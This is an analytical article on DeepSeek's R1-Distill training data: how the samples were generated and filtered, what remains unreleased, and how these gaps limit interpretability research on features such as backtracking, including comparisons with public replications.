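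The subjects in the table don't exactly match the division into reasoning and other samples, since the first four rows add up to 626,933 rather than 600,000. DeepSeek may have counted its software engineering samples, such as program repair and web development, as non-reasoning data in the text and as code in the table. If so, roughly 20,000 code samples came from a different process than the reasoning traces.

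DeepSeek generated the reasoning traces with Dev2, a checkpoint from the end of R1's first round of reinforcement learning. Dev2 scored 74.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.8% for the finished R1. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each question and kept only the correct ones. It checked some answers with fixed rules and others by having DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model, compare them with a reference answer. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks.

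The other samples include writing, factual questions, translation and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek reused parts of V3's fine-tuning data. For some of these tasks, it prompted V3 to write a trace in short paragraphs and a conversational tone before answering. Human annotators checked the results. Simple messages such as "hello" got a reply without a trace.

The distillation settings add little to the learning rates, batch size and number of passes given earlier. The maximum length was 32,768 tokens, and the learning rate fell along a cosine curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

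### What is still missing

The Nature supplement contains three complete samples, one each from mathematics, code and creative writing. The Nature paper's data statement directs readers to DeepSeek's GitHub page for "data samples" and reinforcement-learning prompts. These seem to be examples rather than the whole set, since the supplement describes the same page as providing usage guidelines and a "data sample". An appendix to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* mentions a release of the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, but has "xxx" in place of the address.

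Outside assessments agree that little is public. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives the company a score of 0 for disclosing public datasets, web crawling and user data. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, lists no information at all about post-training data. That goes too far, because the index also lists no peer-reviewed paper and so overlooks what DeepSeek published in *Nature*. There is no sign of a full release as of early October 2026. The missing material includes:

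- nearly all of the 804,745 samples;
- the responses that DeepSeek rejected;
- the code for the filters, including the definition of a long paragraph;
- the Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 checkpoints, and any checkpoints from partway through training the small models;
- the order of the samples, and whether each small model went through them twice or three times.

The number of distinct questions is also unknown. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions for reinforcement learning. If all 395,285 mathematics samples came from those questions, each question would appear with about 15 different traces. The number of distinct mathematics questions is probably between 26,000 and 395,285, because DeepSeek sampled several responses per question but also added new questions at this stage. The number matters because a model trained on 15 solutions to one problem is more likely to memorise the answer.

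DeepSeek estimates that creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 hours of GPU time, worth about $10,000, so making a similar set would not be expensive. But without Dev2, nobody else can generate new traces from the same teacher.

Dev3 would be especially useful for this kind of research. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning V3-Base on the same samples, so V3-Base and Dev3 are in effect a seventh pair, with 671 billion parameters. Dev3 scored 78.1% on the 2024 AIME. The released R1 can't replace it because R1 went through another round of reinforcement learning.

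### Which samples a feature came from

If a researcher found a feature in R1-Distill-Llama-8B that responds to "hmm" and is missing from the base model, the distilled model would not necessarily have learned it from solutions to hard problems. The word also appears in the Nature supplement's creative writing sample, where the task is to write a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The trace opens with "Okay", continues with "Hmm" in the second sentence, and plans two stanzas without backtracking. If V3 wrote this trace, the "hmm" came from the style that DeepSeek asked for and had little to do with reinforcement learning.

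General samples probably contributed few of the hesitation tokens. If, hypothetically, each reasoning trace had ten hesitation tokens and each general sample had one, general samples would account for about 3% of the total.

The general samples could be the main source of other features. Some messages in the set get a trace and others, such as "hello", do not, so the small models had to learn to distinguish the two kinds. A feature that makes this distinction at the start of a response might come largely from general samples, even if it later contributes to hesitation in a mathematics problem. The template features that Hu and colleagues found are active on the markers around a user's message, which presumably appear in every sample.

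The feature's activations show what it responds to now, but not where it came from, because many different training texts could have produced the same response. With the original samples, a researcher could estimate how strongly each one pushed the weights towards the feature, or retrain the model without the general samples. For now, comparing the two models can establish only that fine-tuning on the mixture produced the feature.

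### Whether the models learned backtracking because it helps

The distilled models learned to backtrack by imitation, so a pointless "wait" in the training text counted as much as a useful one. Whether a "wait" was useful could only have mattered earlier, when DeepSeek produced and selected the text.

Reinforcement learning rewarded Dev2 for correct answers, which could have encouraged useful backtracking. But DeepSeek had already inclined the model towards backtracking by favouring reasoning "that incorporates reflection and verification" when it prepared the few thousand traces that started R1's training. Dev2's backtracking therefore reflects both the reward and DeepSeek's choice of traces.

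In the mathematics sample in the supplement, the wording also matches the behaviour only loosely. "Wait" appears four times, introducing a new way of picturing the problem, a check that finds no mistake, the value of 17², and a factorisation. The one clear change of method, from geometry to calculus, begins with "Alternatively".

Keeping only correct traces then changed how common backtracking was. Let *s* be the share of all traces that backtrack, and let *a*(B) and *a*(N) be the accuracy of traces with and without backtracking. After the filter, the share becomes

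*s*′ = *s a*(B) / [*s a*(B) + (1 − *s*) *a*(N)].

The share rises if traces with backtracking are correct more often than the others, and falls if they are correct less often. This change does not measure whether backtracking helps, as the invented numbers below illustrate.

| Problems | Traces | Number written | Accuracy | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | With backtracking | 200 | 95% | 190 |
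| Easy | Without | 800 | 90% | 720 |
| Hard | With backtracking | 800 | 30% | 240 |
| Hard | Without | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Traces with backtracking are more often correct than traces without it, on both easy and hard problems. Yet filtering for correctness reduces their share from 50% (1,000 of 2,000) to 36% (430 of 1,190), because most backtracking happens on hard problems, where few traces of any kind are correct.

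The result also depends on how many traces DeepSeek kept per problem. If it had kept exactly one correct trace for each, easy and hard problems would count equally. About 21% of the traces for easy problems and 86% of those for hard ones would then contain backtracking, or 53% overall, higher than before the filter. DeepSeek's description suggests that it kept every correct response, but doesn't rule out a limit per problem.

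The readability filters could change the share of traces with backtracking again. If they removed 30% of the remaining traces with backtracking and 10% of the others, the 36% in the example would fall to 31%. Unequal rates are plausible, since a trace that changes direction several times has more places where it could become rambling or switch languages, but the filters might equally have removed both kinds at the same rate.

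How often an R1-Distill model backtracks therefore does not show how often Dev2 backtracked or whether backtracking helped Dev2. With the rejected responses, researchers could calculate both.

The filter also removed failures, so except for any mistakes in the checking, the small models learned only from reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer. If Dev2 sometimes abandoned a correct answer and finished with a wrong one, DeepSeek removed that trace. The remaining traces therefore don't show how often backtracking led Dev2 to a wrong answer.

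### New knowledge or better reasoning

Each small model trained on about 2.4 billion tokens of worked mathematics, with two or three passes over the data. Such text can teach facts and techniques as well as ways of reasoning. A mathematical feature that fine-tuning adds, such as the technical ones in Hu and colleagues' adapters, could reflect either kind of learning.

A feature might be active on problems about polynomial roots and make Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots to the coefficients, more likely to appear. Perhaps the base model had never learned the formulas, had learned them but seldom recalled them, or could recall them but not identify the problems where they would help. The last case is closest to what people usually mean by reasoning.

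A recall test, in which each model completes the formula directly without a reasoning trace, can narrow this down. If the base does as well as the R1-Distill model, the feature probably affects when the model uses the formula. If only the R1-Distill model succeeds, fine-tuning either taught it the formula or made an existing memory easier to retrieve. Distinguishing between these requires knowing how often the formula appeared in DeepSeek's samples and, ideally, testing a second model trained without those samples.

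Benchmark scores are also uncertain because the training set may have included some of the test questions in another form. According to the Nature supplement, the mathematics training questions came from competitions held before 2023, and DeepSeek removed text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question. DeepSeek acknowledges that this filter can't catch paraphrases, so benchmarks released before 2024 may overlap with the training data.

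An overlap between the training data and MATH would strengthen Nwadike and colleagues' objection that probes tested on MATH may partly detect memorised answers. The 2025 AIME is a safer source of problems because it took place after DeepSeek released the models.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

A mechanism found in an R1-Distill model may not exist in a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's two models based on Qwen2.5-32B allow the most direct comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning. The table gives their full results, including those on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming contest problems.

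| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2024, majority of 64 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model scores higher on every test, but its lead is much smaller on MATH-500 (2.7 points) than on a single attempt at the AIME (25.6 points). On the AIME, one attempt by the distilled model scores higher than a majority vote over 64 attempts by the reinforcement-learning model. DeepSeek concludes that, for small models, distillation works better than reinforcement learning at the scale it tried.

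That conclusion is reasonable for scores, but the comparison is weaker evidence about mechanisms, even setting aside that only one of the two models is public. The two runs shared a base model but differed in much more than the training method. The reinforcement-learning model was trained on mathematics, code and science, using its own attempts. The distilled model was also trained on general conversation, and it learned from the successful attempts of a network about 20 times its size.

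The updates to the weights also differed greatly in size. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁶ for reinforcement learning and started at 6 × 10⁻⁵ for distillation, which is 30 times as high. With Adam, the kind of optimiser most developers use, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Adding up the learning rates over a whole run therefore gives a rough limit on how far any weight could move:

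- reinforcement learning: 10,000 updates × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.02;
- distillation: 25,000 to 38,000 updates × an average of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ = about 0.8 to 1.2.

The limit is 40 to 60 times higher for distillation. This assumes that DeepSeek used such an optimiser for both runs and kept the learning rate constant during reinforcement learning. Real movements would be much smaller than either limit, because successive updates partly cancel out.

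Update size could also explain Venhoff and colleagues' conclusion that distillation installs new mechanisms while reinforcement learning mostly reuses old ones. Small updates might preserve a base model's mechanisms, and large ones disrupt them, whatever the training method. Distinguishing the two explanations would require distilling a model with updates as small as those in reinforcement learning, then checking whether steering its base model closes more of the gap.

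In another experiment in the Nature supplement, DeepSeek ran about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without a reward for staying in one language. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on, even though DeepSeek had removed mixed-language traces from the reasoning samples. Reinforcement learning might likewise increase some form of backtracking that is rare in the released models.

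It is also unclear what data the 7B model was trained on. In the description of this experiment, the model used "the same cold start data" as R1, which is DeepSeek's term for the few thousand cleaned-up traces from the start of R1's training. The distillation settings mention only the 800,000 samples. Either the 7B model was trained on additional text or the experiment used a different version of the model. The supplement doesn't resolve this discrepancy, which affects one of the most studied of the six pairs.

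### Models retrained on public data

A researcher who retrains a model on public data can change one part of the training set at a time. Hugging Face's replication, OpenR1-Distill-7B, comes closest to one of DeepSeek's pairs because it has the same base as DeepSeek's 7B model, apart from the change to the position encoding. Replicating the R1-Distill models is the first of the project's three goals, according to a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. But the replication's training set has less than half as many samples as DeepSeek's, and its traces were generated by the finished R1 rather than by Dev2.

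An earlier dataset from the same project contains 220,000 R1 traces, all for mathematics problems. In February 2025 the project claimed that models trained on it match DeepSeek's distilled models, presumably in mathematics, according to Ecosyste.ms's copy of the announcement. If so, a model can reach that level without DeepSeek's coding or general samples.

Most public sets leave out the general samples. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, reports that these sets typically pair mathematics or coding problems with one or more validated traces by R1. Like DeepSeek's own data, they therefore favor correct answers, and can't show what the model would have learned from the traces DeepSeek rejected. The survey also examines how far the datasets depend on one another. If two models share much of their training data, finding the same feature in both is weaker confirmation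 than it seems.

The OpenThoughts project tested the choices behind its datasets in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. None of the answer-filtering methods it tried significantly improved accuracy. DeepSeek's filter may therefore have had little effect on the small models' scores, but it could still have changed how often they backtrack, which accuracy doesn't measure. The project's OpenThinker3-7B is a poor substitute for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B because it has a different base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a different teacher, QwQ-32B.

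Smaller training sets help with the question of knowledge. The s1 project fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 traces, which are too few to teach much new mathematics. Ward, Riechers and Shai used 1,000 traces by R1 for their rank-1 LoRAs and the same starting model. A rank-1 LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and trains only two vectors, *p* and *q*:

*W* → *W* + *pq*ᵀ.

For an input *x*, the change to the output is *p*(*q*·*x*), so the single number *q*·*x* measures how active the adaptation is at each token. These small changes achieved 73% to 90% of the benchmark performance of full fine-tuning. A researcher can read all 1,000 training traces and look for the text responsible for a given signal, which nobody outside DeepSeek can do for the R1-Distill models.

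The result supports the view that a model with instruction tuning already has most of what it needs to reason at length, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's fine-tuning worked the same way. The R1-Distill models were trained on 800 times as many samples, which gave them far more opportunity to acquire knowledge and new mechanisms, and five of them started without instruction tuning.

### Why a replication doesn't identify the original cause

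If someone trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on public mathematics traces and it developed the same "hmm" feature as DeepSeek's 7B model, this would show that mathematics traces are enough to produce the feature. But the code or the conversation in DeepSeek's mixture might also have been enough.

Training on each kind of data separately is more informative about the source of a feature than training on the full mixture. A researcher could do ten training runs on mathematics traces alone and ten on general samples alone, each with a different random order. If the feature appears in nine runs of each kind, either source could explain it in DeepSeek's model. If it appears in nine mathematics runs but only one general run, mathematics is a much more likely source. Even then, the conclusion about DeepSeek's model depends on the public traces being similar enough to the originals, which nobody can check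 directly.

The same reasoning applies to backtracking. A researcher could train one model on correct traces and another on an unfiltered sample from the same teacher, then compare how often they backtrack. The difference would be a sound estimate of the filter's effect for that teacher and those problems. In DeepSeek's case, the effect could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction, because it depends on the mix of problem difficulty and the number of traces per problem, as the invented example shows.

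The weights provide a partial check on how closely a replication followed the original. OpenR1-Distill-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B share a starting point, so subtracting Qwen2.5-Math-7B from each leaves two sets of changes, Δ₁ and Δ₂. For each weight matrix, compute

similarity = (Δ₁·Δ₂) / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖).

Unrelated changes to a matrix with millions of entries would give a value very close to zero. A clearly positive value in the MLPs would mean the two training sets changed those weights in a similar direction, which would make experiments on the replication more relevant to DeepSeek's model. The attention matrices are harder to compare because some of their weights in OpenR1-Distill-7B may have changed to adjust to the new position encoding.

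A low value would be difficult to interpret, since two networks can perform the same computation with different weights. The researcher would then need to compare the networks' internal behaviour, for example by using a backtracking direction from one model to steer the other. If that worked both ways, the two models would share a mechanism, regardless of the text that had produced it in each.
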